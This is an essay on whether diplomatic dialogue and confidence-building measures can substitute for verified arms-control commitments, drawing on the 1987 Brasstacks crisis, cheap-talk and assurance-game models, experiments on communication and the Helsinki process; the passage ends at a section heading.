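# Confidence-building measures and standing forums in arms control: can dialogue substitute for verified commitments?

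## What forums, confidence-building measures and verified commitments are

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that shows a state's military intentions, or makes misunderstanding less likely, without limiting its weapons. Typical examples are giving notice of a military exercise, inviting foreign officers to watch it, exchanging troop figures, and keeping a telephone line open between two headquarters. Governments took such steps for centuries before the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, according to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. In arms control in the stricter sense, a state promises to keep its forces or conduct within some limit, and others can check whether it does.

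States that distrust each other often begin with talks and notifications, and agree to limits years later or never. Diplomats and scholars have long disagreed about whether these early steps lead to limits, are useful without them, or help governments avoid them.

### The security dilemma

Two states can drift towards war without either wanting one. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies.

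A crisis between India and Pakistan illustrates the mechanism. In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held Brasstacks, the largest exercise in the subcontinent's history, in the Rajasthan desert. The general in charge maintained that he was testing new military concepts, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Pakistan's leaders saw the exercise as a provocation and perhaps the prelude to an attack, according to Chari (2013) in *Nuclear Signaling in South Asia*. They mobilised, and by January the two armies faced each other along stretches of the border.

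The first misreading then led to a second, which Grant Smith, who ran the US State Department's India office at the time, described in an oral history published by ADST (2017), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. A Pakistani armoured division had left its garrison, or had failed to return on schedule, because of the exercise. Indian commanders lost track of it and thought it was at a threatening point near their border. It was actually farther back, covering the routes an invader might take. The United States knew this from its satellites, and its diplomats told the Indians that the division was not where they thought, without telling them where it was.

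Some analysts dispute that this was a misunderstanding. According to the Stimson Center's *Investigating Crises*, they believed that the Indian army chief, General Sundarji, hoped to prompt a war in which India could destroy Pakistan's young nuclear programme. That reading would need evidence that his troops carried enough ammunition and supplies for a real campaign. The dispute matters because the security dilemma concerns states with compatible goals, a point made explicit in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later restatement of Jervis's argument. If Sundarji did want a war, Pakistan's generals did not misread the situation, and Indian reassurances would have been false. Both situations would have looked much the same to Pakistan in January 1987.

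Jervis explained the logic with a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet nobody will wait for it unless he expects the rest to wait too. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when each side gains more from cooperating (or loses less if the other cheats), gains less from cheating (or fares worse if everyone cheats), and more strongly expects the other to cooperate. Dialogue mainly affects expectations. Inspections can reduce the loss from being cheated by giving warning, and limits on forces can reduce the gain from cheating.

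### Six steps from talk to limits

In 1988 the United Nations Disarmament Commission agreed guidelines for CBMs, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in its *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions* (1988). The guidelines describe confidence-building as a gradual process that moves from loose declarations towards specific, checkable obligations. They do not number the stages, but the process can be divided into six.

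| Step | What the other side learns | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | What officials are willing to say about their aims and fears | Nothing |
| Declared principle | The standard a government accepts in public | Reputation: a breach brings embarrassment |
| Notification | The time, place and size of an activity, as the acting state reports them | Surprise: an unannounced activity now looks suspicious |
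| Observation | What invited foreigners see on a visit that the host arranges | False notices, at the places on the tour |
| Inspection with no right of refusal | What the inspectors choose to look at | Concealment |
| Verified limit | Whether forces or conduct stay under an agreed ceiling | The forces or conduct themselves |

India's Brasstacks exercise illustrates the differences between a declared principle, notification, observation and inspection. India and Pakistan were already bound by the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force, but that gave neither side any information about where the other's divisions were. Notification would have given Pakistan's staff the size of the exercise, on which published accounts still disagree. ADST lists sixteen divisions, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts ten divisions and three brigades, with more than half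 a million men. Pakistani observers might have seen whether the troops carried live ammunition, if India chose to show them. Inspectors with a right of entry could have chosen for themselves which depot to inspect.

A verified limit would have altered the Brasstacks exercise. The 1999 Vienna Document, a European agreement, restricts how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops a state may hold within three years, and Brasstacks involved at least twelve times that many troops.

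The important difference on the scale is between observation and inspection. In measures short of inspection, the acting state decides what others find out, so a government planning an attack can issue a notice or conduct a tour as easily as an honest one. European governments tried to fix this weakness in the 1980s with a stricter form, the confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM). A CSBM is militarily significant, open to verification and politically binding, meaning that governments accept it as an obligation although nobody can enforce it as treaty law.

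Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a commitment. Governments may rely on inspectors or on national technical means, which are their own satellites and sensors and need no help from the state under scrutiny. The United Nations Disarmament Commission also adopted principles for verification. According to these principles, good arrangements produce clear and timely evidence of compliance or breach, no arrangement is foolproof, and a method's adequacy can be judged only in relation to a particular agreement. It follows from the last principle that a promise to act responsibly cannot be adequately verified, because no inspector could say what would count as breaking it.

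States need not take the steps in order. The guidelines treat gradual progress as normal but accept that states might sometimes achieve far-reaching arrangements early.

### Forum, measure, commitment

Calling forums, confidence-building measures and commitments all "dialogue" causes much confusion. A standing forum is a body or series of meetings in which states discuss security regularly, whether or not a negotiation is under way. Officials may attend (Track 1), or scholars and scientists with no official role (Track 2). A confidence-building measure is an action states take, such as sending a notice. A verified commitment is a specific promise about conduct or capability, and others can check whether it is kept by agreed or independent means.

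Forums, confidence-building measures (CBMs) and verified commitments can each exist without the others. The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons is an example of a forum on its own. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. According to Puscas, governments there have discussed CBMs for years without working out what the measures would be. They have also not agreed a treaty on these weapons.

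The other two cases come from a later India–Pakistan crisis, in 1990. William Clark, then at the US embassy in Delhi, recalled that the commander of the Indian army showed the Americans on his maps where his forces were and later let the US defence attaché go and check. This was a fairly strong confidence-building measure, taken without a forum or a promise. In the same crisis, the American envoy Robert Gates told the Indians that Pakistan had agreed to close 31 training camps. This was a commitment without a forum or a measure to support it, and Clark also told ADST that the Pakistanis later denied having made it.

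In practice, the categories overlap. Puscas reports that some participants in UN talks on cybersecurity counted attendance itself as a CBM. Under that definition, no forum could fail to build confidence, so it is better to ask what the attendance led to.

### Four questions in place of one

Whether dialogue can substitute for verified commitments is too broad a question to test. It breaks into four that evidence could settle, at least in part:

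1. Does dialogue by itself change military conduct? A yes would need troops, exercises or weapons programmes that differ from what the state would otherwise have chosen.
2. Does it prevent accidents and misreadings? Here the aims of both sides may stay exactly as they were, so long as a false alarm ends sooner.
3. Does it lead to verified commitments later? The order of events is not enough, because the same thaw in relations might have produced both the talks and the treaty.
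4. Does it delay or replace them? That requires some reason to think a verified agreement was within reach when the governments settled for talk.

The argument that dialogue can substitute for verified commitments rests mainly on the danger of accidents and misreadings. *Brasstacks and Beyond*, the main study of the 1987 crisis, which Chari co-wrote, concluded that the real concern was a large conventional war triggered by accident or mutual misperception. An ambassador passed on one true sentence that removed a reason to move troops, and no treaty could have been ready in time. Talk can also bring up options that planners have overlooked. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but never mentioned that neither might build. Experience with early voluntary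 measures can also make it easier to agree on more demanding ones, as the United Nations guidelines anticipate. Long-standing voluntary practices acquire some force too. Puscas found that governments have reacted sternly when a state abruptly dropped one.

The case for "no" can start from the same ambassador's sentence, which carried weight because a third country with satellites backed it. If Pakistani generals had said it, the Indians would have had to consider that a Pakistan about to attack would say the same. Theorists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing and nobody is bound by them. They contrast it with a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. Jervis points out that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors, so an accurate account of today's intentions may be of little use in five years. In an earlier framing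 paper of the same title, Puscas (2022) listed selective implementation and deception among the common problems of CBMs, and added that CBMs do not address the root causes of conflict. Implementation is selective under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, where member states file their CBM forms rarely and inconsistently. A government that wants no limits can also attend a forum for years without agreeing to any, and offer its attendance as proof of good faith.

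Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different situations. Reassurance helps when neither side wants a fight and someone trustworthy can correct a mistake. It helps much less when one side is hiding something, or when the only available source of information is the party under suspicion.

### What governments say about substitution

States disagree about how CBMs relate to binding rules. Puscas recorded this split in the expert group on autonomous weapons, where countries with very different aims all speak well of CBMs. The Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing states) and a group of mainly Latin American, African and Asian countries stressed that CBMs must not replace a legally binding instrument. Pakistan argued that CBMs make sense in the context of binding rules. Türkiye wanted a step-by-step approach that gave CBMs priority. Russia's working paper described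 CBMs as useful to collective security and did not tie them to a treaty. Britain held that a legally binding instrument could not adequately replace CBMs, and that states would still need CBMs to implement one if they agreed it.

Both sides of the debate can cite the 1988 United Nations guidelines on CBMs. Under the guidelines, CBMs must be "neither a substitute nor a precondition" for disarmament and cannot supersede verification, but states may develop them independently of any disarmament agreement. A later UN working group on cybersecurity, whose report the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, found that the guidelines remained relevant, so the ambiguity persists.

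These positions are poor evidence about whether CBMs work because, as Puscas observes, each state's view of CBMs matched its existing position in the group. Governments that want a treaty warn against substituting CBMs for it, while several that have shown less interest in a treaty consider CBMs valuable in themselves.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A formal model can show, under its stated assumptions, that talk could change behaviour when two sides share enough interests and could not when they don't. It cannot establish whether India and Pakistan share enough interests. Laboratory games involve real people, and Jervis could already cite experiments in which players responded to payoffs much as his argument predicted. Unlike a general staff, however, those players know the payoffs and don't risk losing a war.

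Histories provide the motives and sequence of events needed to answer the first and third questions. But each crisis happens only once, and the participants disagree about what ended it. On Brasstacks, Smith pointed to the satellite information and a negotiated withdrawal. Robert Oakley, who worked on the region at the US National Security Council, told ADST that the main credit belonged to a cricket match that the two leaders agreed to watch together, and some to American intelligence. The chronology in *Brasstacks and Beyond*, which Chari summarises, puts the peak of tension at 23 January 1987, the day the two governments agreed to hold talks and reactivated the hotline between their military operations directorates. Any or all of these accounts could be right. Attempts to copy one region's forum in another come closer to a repeated trial, although the regions differ in many ways.

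Statistics across many countries can show whether members of forums fight less or arm less. They can't easily show whether membership is the cause, because states that already expect peace may be more likely to join. They are also limited to what researchers can count, and treaty signatures are easier to count than cases in which a state corrected its misreading of another.

The most direct evidence on accidents is the operational record of an incident channel, which is an agreed line and procedure for telling another government about a dangerous event. The record can show who called, how soon, about what and whether anyone answered, but not what would have happened without the call. To judge that, historians have to ask the people who were there.

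## Formal models of talk and trust, and their laboratory tests

If Pakistan's generals had vouched for their own armoured division in January 1987, their assurance would have been cheap talk. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, have worked out when such a message should change a listener's mind, and experimenters have tested some of their models on paid volunteers.

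### When costless words carry information

A message that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody can still be useful if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how far the two sides' interests can differ for this to hold. In their model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks. The sender gives a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

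In a military version of their standard example, a state's strength lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A rival wants to estimate it correctly, while the state wants the estimate to be 5 points too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the estimate's distance from what it wants. Exact numbers can't work, because the state would add 5, the rival would learn to subtract 5, the state would then add 10, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Three vague messages can still work: "weak" (below 13), "middling" (13 to 47) and "strong" (above 47). A state at 45 truthfully says "middling" because it wants the rival to guess 50, and the resulting guess of 30 is closer to that than the guess of 73 that would follow "strong". If the state wanted an overestimate of 25 points or more, the rival could learn nothing from its messages.

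Crises tend to fall at the bad end of that scale. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when a bargain would spare both sides the losses of war. In his model, state A can seize as much as it thinks state B will tolerate, and B can first announce what it would fight for. If A took less whenever B sounded tougher, B would sound as tough as possible whatever its real intentions. A would therefore learn nothing, and the announcement would not change the risk of war. Germany's leaders reasoned this way in July 1914. Their foreign secretary wrote on 18 July that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", three days before the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia.

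Fearon allowed for exceptions. Cheap talk can show that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, and states that deal with each other often enough in similar situations may protect a reputation for honesty. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, found another exception by letting the threatened state build arms, change its alliances or strike first, as well as fight or back down. Making a threat is then risky, because the other side may start treating the state that made it as an enemy, and so even cheap talk can change what governments believe about each other's intentions.

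These are mostly models of threats, in which each side wants the other to give way. Confidence-building measures pose a different problem because they are meant to reassure, and both sides may gain if the message is believed.

### An assurance game, and Aumann's objection

Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to explain the security dilemma. In the formal version, two states each choose to restrain their arms or to race, and each outcome has a numerical payoff.

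| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. Restraint is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side prefers to restrain if it is assured that the other will. If a conversation raises A's estimate from 60% to 70%, A's best choice changes from racing to restraint, even though neither side has made an enforceable promise.

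Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected that talking shouldn't make restraint any more likely. If A restrains rather than races, B gets 4 instead of 0 when B restrains, and 3 instead of 2 when B races. B therefore wants A to restrain in either case and will say "we intend to restrain" whatever it plans to do, so A learns nothing from the message. Farrell and Rabin accepted this logic but suspected that people would cooperate anyway. They reasoned that a speaker who expects to be believed does best by doing what it said it would.

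*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds with changing anonymous partners. One player in each pair filled in a slip reading "I intend to play" A or B, and then both chose. One version of the game had the same two-thirds confidence threshold as the table above, and the other two had higher thresholds. Across the three versions, pairs reached the best joint outcome 86% of the time with the slip and 16% of the time without it, which sharply contradicts the prediction from Aumann's logic.

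The objection held up better in a Manchester experiment. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran two similar games with 160 people, who announced their intentions to each other simultaneously by computer. In the first game, a player who meant to play safe had no reason to care what the partner did, so a false promise gained nothing. Talk raised the best joint outcome from 2% of plays to 70%. In the second, a false promise could benefit the player who made it, so the objection applies, and talk raised the best joint outcome only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even after both players announced that they would cooperate, fewer than half of their choices were cooperative. Talk also left more players cooperating alone, with such mismatches rising from 27% of outcomes to 47%.

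Charness then ran a game with the second Manchester game's payoffs and his own paper slips, and players reached the best outcome 84% of the time. He was not certain why, but two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, and a handwritten message may be taken more seriously than a typed one. Timing also mattered in his own sessions, where the best outcome fell to 38% when everybody knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the slip. With this order, when the slip announced cooperation, senders and receivers together cooperated 60 times out of 60 in one group and 3 times out of 46 in another. Ministries might conclude that explaining a decision before making it will do more good than giving the same explanation afterwards, although the theory gives no clear reason why the order should matter.

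All this depends on restraint being the best reply to restraint. Suppose a state that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. Racing then gives it 5 rather than 4 if the other state restrains, and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Racing is better in both cases, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of assurance can change that in a single round. Charness included a prisoner's dilemma as a check, and his senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 plays but kept the promise in seven.

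### A few hostile leaders among many peaceful ones

Real governments don't know which of these two games they are in, because they don't know the other side's payoffs. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models that uncertainty by giving each leader a cost of attacking that only the leader knows. Most leaders would rather stay at peace with a peaceful neighbour, but a few have costs so low that they would attack whatever the neighbour did.

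In a numerical example, each leader's cost of attacking is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a peaceful state loses 2 if it is attacked, and a state that attacks a peaceful one gains 0.01. Only 1% of leaders would then attack even if they were sure the other side was peaceful. But leaders with slightly higher costs will also attack, for fear of facing one of that 1%, which brings the total to about 3%. Fear of that 3% raises the total to 7%, and further rounds raise it to 15%, 31%, 62% and finally everyone. The two leaders go to war because neither can rule out that the other is one of the original 1%, though almost certainly neither is.

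If the leaders can exchange one free message each, "Hawk" or "Dove", before they act, the messages can be informative even though aggressors also have a reason to say "Dove". In the equilibrium Baliga and Sjöström found, leaders with middling costs say "Hawk". They care most about knowing what the other leader will do, and after saying "Hawk" they can tell from the other's message. Two leaders who both say "Hawk" recognise each other as people who would rather not fight, and hold back. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both attack. Two who say "Dove" stay at peace unless one of them is among the toughest leaders, who say "Dove" to deceive. With the numbers above, only about 8% of those who say "Dove" are deceivers, so the peaceable majority are willing to risk holding back. The chance of peace rises from zero to about 68%. If born aggressors are one in a thousand and the gain from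 surprise shrinks to match, it rises to about 88%.

The opposite case matters more for arms control. As the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour grows, a larger share of leaders would attack. Once that share reaches somewhat under 4% in this example, the equations have no solution and this form of communication no longer works. A weapon expected to give a decisive advantage to whoever used it first would push a relationship past that point, even if neither government had become more malicious.

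The model should not be relied on too heavily. Its result that two threats produce peace has no obvious counterpart in diplomacy. As Clark and colleagues point out about pre-play messages in general, an equilibrium in which talk works also never rules out one in which everybody ignores it. Talk can also do harm. Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist who belongs to one side, wants war and can only make public statements. Both leaders know exactly what he is, but his provocations still raise the risk of war because each leader expects the other to react to them.

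### Acts that a hostile state would not copy

Costly signals are the usual remedy for cheap talk. Fearon listed five such signals: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making promises that voters would punish a leader for breaking. Each shows a willingness to fight but can also make war more likely, and the signals that best distinguish resolute states from bluffing ones are often those that carry a real danger of war.

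*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models two states that each suspect the other of wanting to exploit them. One can reassure the other by making a first concession that is small enough for an honest state to risk but too large for a state that is only pretending to be honest. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions under Gorbachev, including the unilateral withdrawal of troops and tanks from Eastern Europe, persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

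In the worked games, a deceiver gains more from being trusted than an honest state does. A state with the assurance payoffs gains 2 if the other side believes it, since the outcome moves from mutual racing (2) to mutual restraint (4). A state that would get 5 from racing alone gains 3 from the same trust. A gesture that lowers both states' payoffs equally, such as an expensive summit, therefore can't separate the two, because any loss large enough to deter the deceiver would also deter the honest state. The gesture has to lower the honest state's payoff by less than 2 and the deceiver's by more than 3. Withdrawing bridge-building units from a border fits, because only an army that plans to cross rivers needs them there. An obligation to admit inspectors, as in the European inspections agreed at Stockholm in 1986, works in a similar way because it is most burdensome for a government with preparations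 to hide.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to revise their view of Iran after hearing of costly signals were those who had needed reassurance least. Sceptics discounted the signals, which drove opinions further apart. This is a problem for Kydd's theory in practice, because a reassuring gesture has to persuade the other side's hawks.

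### Repetition, and the chance of getting caught

Because rival states interact repeatedly, they have another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Both can show restraint until one catches the other racing, then return to racing permanently. In standard notation, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, P the payoff from mutual racing, and T (for temptation) the payoff from racing alone. Here R is 4 and P is 2. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of payoff next round, and q is the chance that a side detects the other's cheating in any one round.

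A cheat gains T − R at once. If the other side detects it, the cheat loses R − P in every later round, and the present value of that loss is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Restraint holds when the gain is no bigger than the loss multiplied by the chance of incurring it, which gives

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

When d is 0.9, the full punishment is worth 18, so even a small chance of detection is enough to deter a government facing a temptation of 1. The table gives the chance of detection needed per round for different temptations, with a second column for a government that cares much less about the future.

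| Payoff from racing alone (T) | Patient state (d = 0.9) | Impatient state (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | Restraint fails |
| 20 | 89% | Restraint fails |
| 25 | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

When cheating brings little, ordinary diplomatic contact and a few newspaper reports might provide the 6% chance of detection needed to deter it. But no forum provides near-certain detection, so dialogue can do less by itself as the advantage from cheating becomes more decisive. The second column supports Jervis's remark that sincere leaders can't bind their successors. A government that expects to leave office soon, or expects its rival to be replaced, has less reason to protect a long relationship.

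The formula assumes that punishment follows detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, disputes this, arguing that Washington gives such priority to the arms control process that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a government responds to only half of the violations it detects, the detection chance needed at T = 5 doubles to 11%, which is still easy to reach. At T = 20 it rises to 178%, which is impossible. When temptation is high, reluctance to punish can therefore make an agreement fail even if its inspectors are excellent, and a government anxious to preserve a forum may well be reluctant.

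Real monitoring also produces false alarms, which the formula leaves out. Under its strict rule, a single mistaken accusation would end cooperation for ever. Talk is useful here even between states that don't trust each other, because an accused government can point to evidence that the accuser can check for itself.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments often refuse verification despite its benefits, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explained why. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see how well the base is guarded, how much ammunition it holds and which equipment doesn't work. The inspected state therefore gives its rival some protection against cheating, but also information that would help in planning an attack.

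In their model, one state might arm, and the other might monitor it and respond with an arms race or war. The first state can stay closed, leaving the other with only its spies and satellites, or open itself up through inspections, overflights and reports. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming but reveal so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If spies and satellites suffice, the two can agree without inspections. If they don't, an agreement needs a level of openness that meets both conditions, and sometimes no such level exists.

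In Coe and Vaynman's model, if openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In the table above, restraint fails at T = 25 even with certain detection, because the simple game lets the cheat collect the whole prize before anyone reacts. Coe and Vaynman use short periods, so perfect monitoring catches arming as it starts, and they let the monitoring state reward compliance with better terms on other disputes. Inspection that arrives after a weapon is ready is closer to the simple game.

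The navies of the 1920s and 1930s fit the first case. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. The Washington and London treaties limited large warships without inspections. Aircraft and conscript armies were harder to limit. For example, a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused because its stocks had run dangerously low. It feared that if the French saw the "bareness of the cupboard", they would stop believing in its guarantee against a German attack.

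Intermediate-range missiles could travel on mobile launchers and escape satellites at night. In the talks on these missiles, Washington first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in American plants. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators settled on close access to a single production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical information about the others. The treaty followed in 1987. Through dialogue, the negotiators had found a way to inspect one thing without exposing the rest, which satellites couldn't do. However, they were negotiating a specific limit, which is more than most forums attempt.

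By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed inspectors. American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman point out that the office in charge of hiding the weapons also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and that the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials worry that inspections would endanger the regime.

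Baliga and Sjöström interpret the same behaviour differently. In their model, a weak state doesn't know whether a strong state is greedy or fearful. A greedy state would attack if it learned that the weak state had no weapons, and a fearful one would attack if it learned that the weak state was armed. Ambiguity about the weak state's weapons can deter both. Compulsory inspections would remove the ambiguity, invite one kind of attack or the other, and might push the weak state to arm. Coe and Vaynman think investigators were wrong to explain Iraq's conduct as a bluff aimed at Iran or at domestic enemies. The recordings support their account of the inspections, although a ruler can have two reasons for secrecy. In both accounts, a state with no weapons to hide may have good grounds for keeping inspectors out, so a government's preference for talk over verification is weak evidence of bad faith.

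How much of history the trade-off explains is less certain. Coe and Vaynman report that their cases cover about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, not how much of the spending better inspection designs would have prevented. Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds of missile talks, so the inspection plan was not the only difference between them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforcement becomes a serious question only when both sides are open to a deal in principle. New Books Network (2026) summarises a later book by Vaynman as arguing that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible.

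Third parties can partly solve this problem. A trusted monitor could look at everything and report only whether the state was complying. Baliga and Sjöström suggest, as a question for future research, that a mediator might also bring peace where direct talk fails. Both approaches require the rivals to trust the same outsider, as India was willing to trust American satellites in 1987.

### Whether talk can change what states want

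The models so far hold each state's payoffs fixed, so talk can change only what one side believes about the other. A rival school holds that regular contact changes the payoffs too. In *Security Communities*, Adler and Barnett (1998) revived the older idea of a security community, a group of states, such as the Nordic countries, whose people no longer expect to settle disputes by war. In their view, shared institutions and long habits of dealing with each other can help build such a community, until its members stop planning to fight one another.

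Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, gave the leading role to networks of experts who share a view of how a problem works and advise governments that are unsure. Adler applied this idea to nuclear weapons. In his account, American strategists developed the case for limiting missile defences, Soviet scientists heard it at unofficial meetings, and the two governments signed a treaty limiting those defences in 1972. Johnston (2008), in *Social States*, studied Chinese officials in international security bodies, including the ASEAN forum, and distinguished three processes: newcomers copy the group's routines, they respond to praise and embarrassment, and some come to accept its arguments.

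The worked games can represent this theory too. In the version where racing alone yields 5, racing is always the better choice. Suppose a government's officials come to see breaking an understanding as shameful, and the shame reduces the value of racing alone by 1.5. Racing alone then yields 3.5, less than the 4 from mutual restraint, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Restraint becomes the better choice once the officials think the other side is at least 80% likely to show restraint. But unless the other side's officials change as well, the shame only makes the first government easier to exploit.

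Critics doubt that the change happens, or that it reaches the people who make policy. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the powerful and have little independent effect on how states behave. The evidence is also often ambiguous. A government that becomes more cooperative after ten years in a forum may have absorbed its norms, or may have found a cooperative reputation useful. The 1972 treaty is ambiguous in the same way, since missile defences were expensive and unlikely to work, which gave both sides reasons to limit them without any persuasion from scientists. The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when cooperation goes against a government's interests and nobody is watching, but outsiders rarely get to observe that.

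In laboratory experiments, talk does better than game theory predicts. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of eight a shared resource that paid well until they overused it. Groups with large endowments that could neither talk nor fine one another earned about 21% of the best possible return. Talk before each round raised this to about 73%, although nobody could enforce any agreement. Groups that could fine but not talk earned about 37%, and only 9% after the costs of fining. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines did best, at about 93%, or 90% after costs. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom stressed how far the effect of talk departed from the theory. She and others later found much the same in a computer game in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens (press report, *Communication trumps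 penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, 2010).

Reviews of many experiments also find that discussion raises cooperation. Sally (1995) pooled studies of social dilemmas from 1958 to 1992 and found an increase of roughly 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The effect was more than twice as big for face-to-face conversation (1.21 standard deviations) as for written messages (0.46). This partly explains why Charness's anonymous players, who had one slip of paper and a new partner each round, broke nearly all of their promises in the prisoner's dilemma.

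Researchers have not settled why talk works so well. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five explanations, which can all be true: people form a group identity, understand the task better, learn who is cooperative, make promises to each other and build norms. A better understanding of the task could plausibly carry over to generals exchanging information about a military exercise, but a group identity is harder to imagine between two general staffs.

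Students playing for about ten dollars are weak evidence about states, because they risk little by trusting a stranger and gain little by betraying one. They are also anonymous and can't build a reputation, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and so may have more reason to keep their word. The use of students rather than officials may matter less, since Kertzer (2022) compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people and found that the two groups usually responded in much the same way. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the collapse in kept promises when Charness made betrayal profitable, are therefore more reliable than any particular percentage. Even so, the eight people who talked in Ostrom and colleagues' experiment also decided how much to take, whereas a diplomat returns from a forum to ministers and generals who took no part in the talks.

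## The Helsinki process from 1972 to 1990

The Helsinki process began in November 1972, when ambassadors met near Helsinki to plan a Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). In 1975 the leaders of 35 states (the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania) signed the conference's Final Act and agreed to tell one another about large military exercises on a voluntary basis. In 1986 the same 35 states agreed to admit foreign inspectors, with no right to refuse them. Historians still argue about how much the intervening eleven years of meetings contributed to this change.

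### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept the borders and governments that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe. Its foreign minister, Molotov, proposed an all-European security treaty as early as 1954, with the United States only as an observer, according to the introductory history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). Western governments were suspicious, and in 1969 British intelligence considered the latest Soviet call for a conference "an instrument of propaganda", according to a chronology from King's College London.

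NATO eventually agreed to attend if the United States and Canada were full participants, the agenda included human rights and contacts between ordinary people, the two sides settled the status of Berlin, and the Soviet bloc joined separate talks on cutting troops in Central Europe. Henry Kissinger went to Moscow in September 1972 to trade NATO's attendance at the conference for the Soviet bloc's participation in the troop talks. Each side cared little about the talks the other wanted.

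The smaller European countries, not the superpowers, pushed for the military measures, according to a briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. They feared that a large exercise could hide preparations for a surprise attack, a concern that the OSCE says lay behind the Helsinki measures. Soviet-led armies had held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia shortly before they invaded it in 1968. Yugoslavia, which was communist but outside the Soviet bloc, cared most about the inviolability of existing borders, as Zivotic (2025) shows from Yugoslav archives.

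West Germany wanted to keep open the chance of peaceful unification, so it fought for a comma in the sentence on frontiers in the CSCE's *Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe Final Act* (1975). Its talking points of February 1975, which Hakkarainen quotes, called "the insertion of the comma" an indispensable goal. The final text has the comma after the word "changed". The sentence therefore first establishes that frontiers can change and then adds the conditions of international law, peaceful means and agreement, whereas without the comma it would read more like a restriction. Moscow thus got a pledge that nobody would attack frontiers, but no guarantee that they were permanent. NATO (1975) observed that Eastern governments nevertheless presented the Final Act's principles as practically a peace treaty.

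### Consensus, baskets and follow-up meetings

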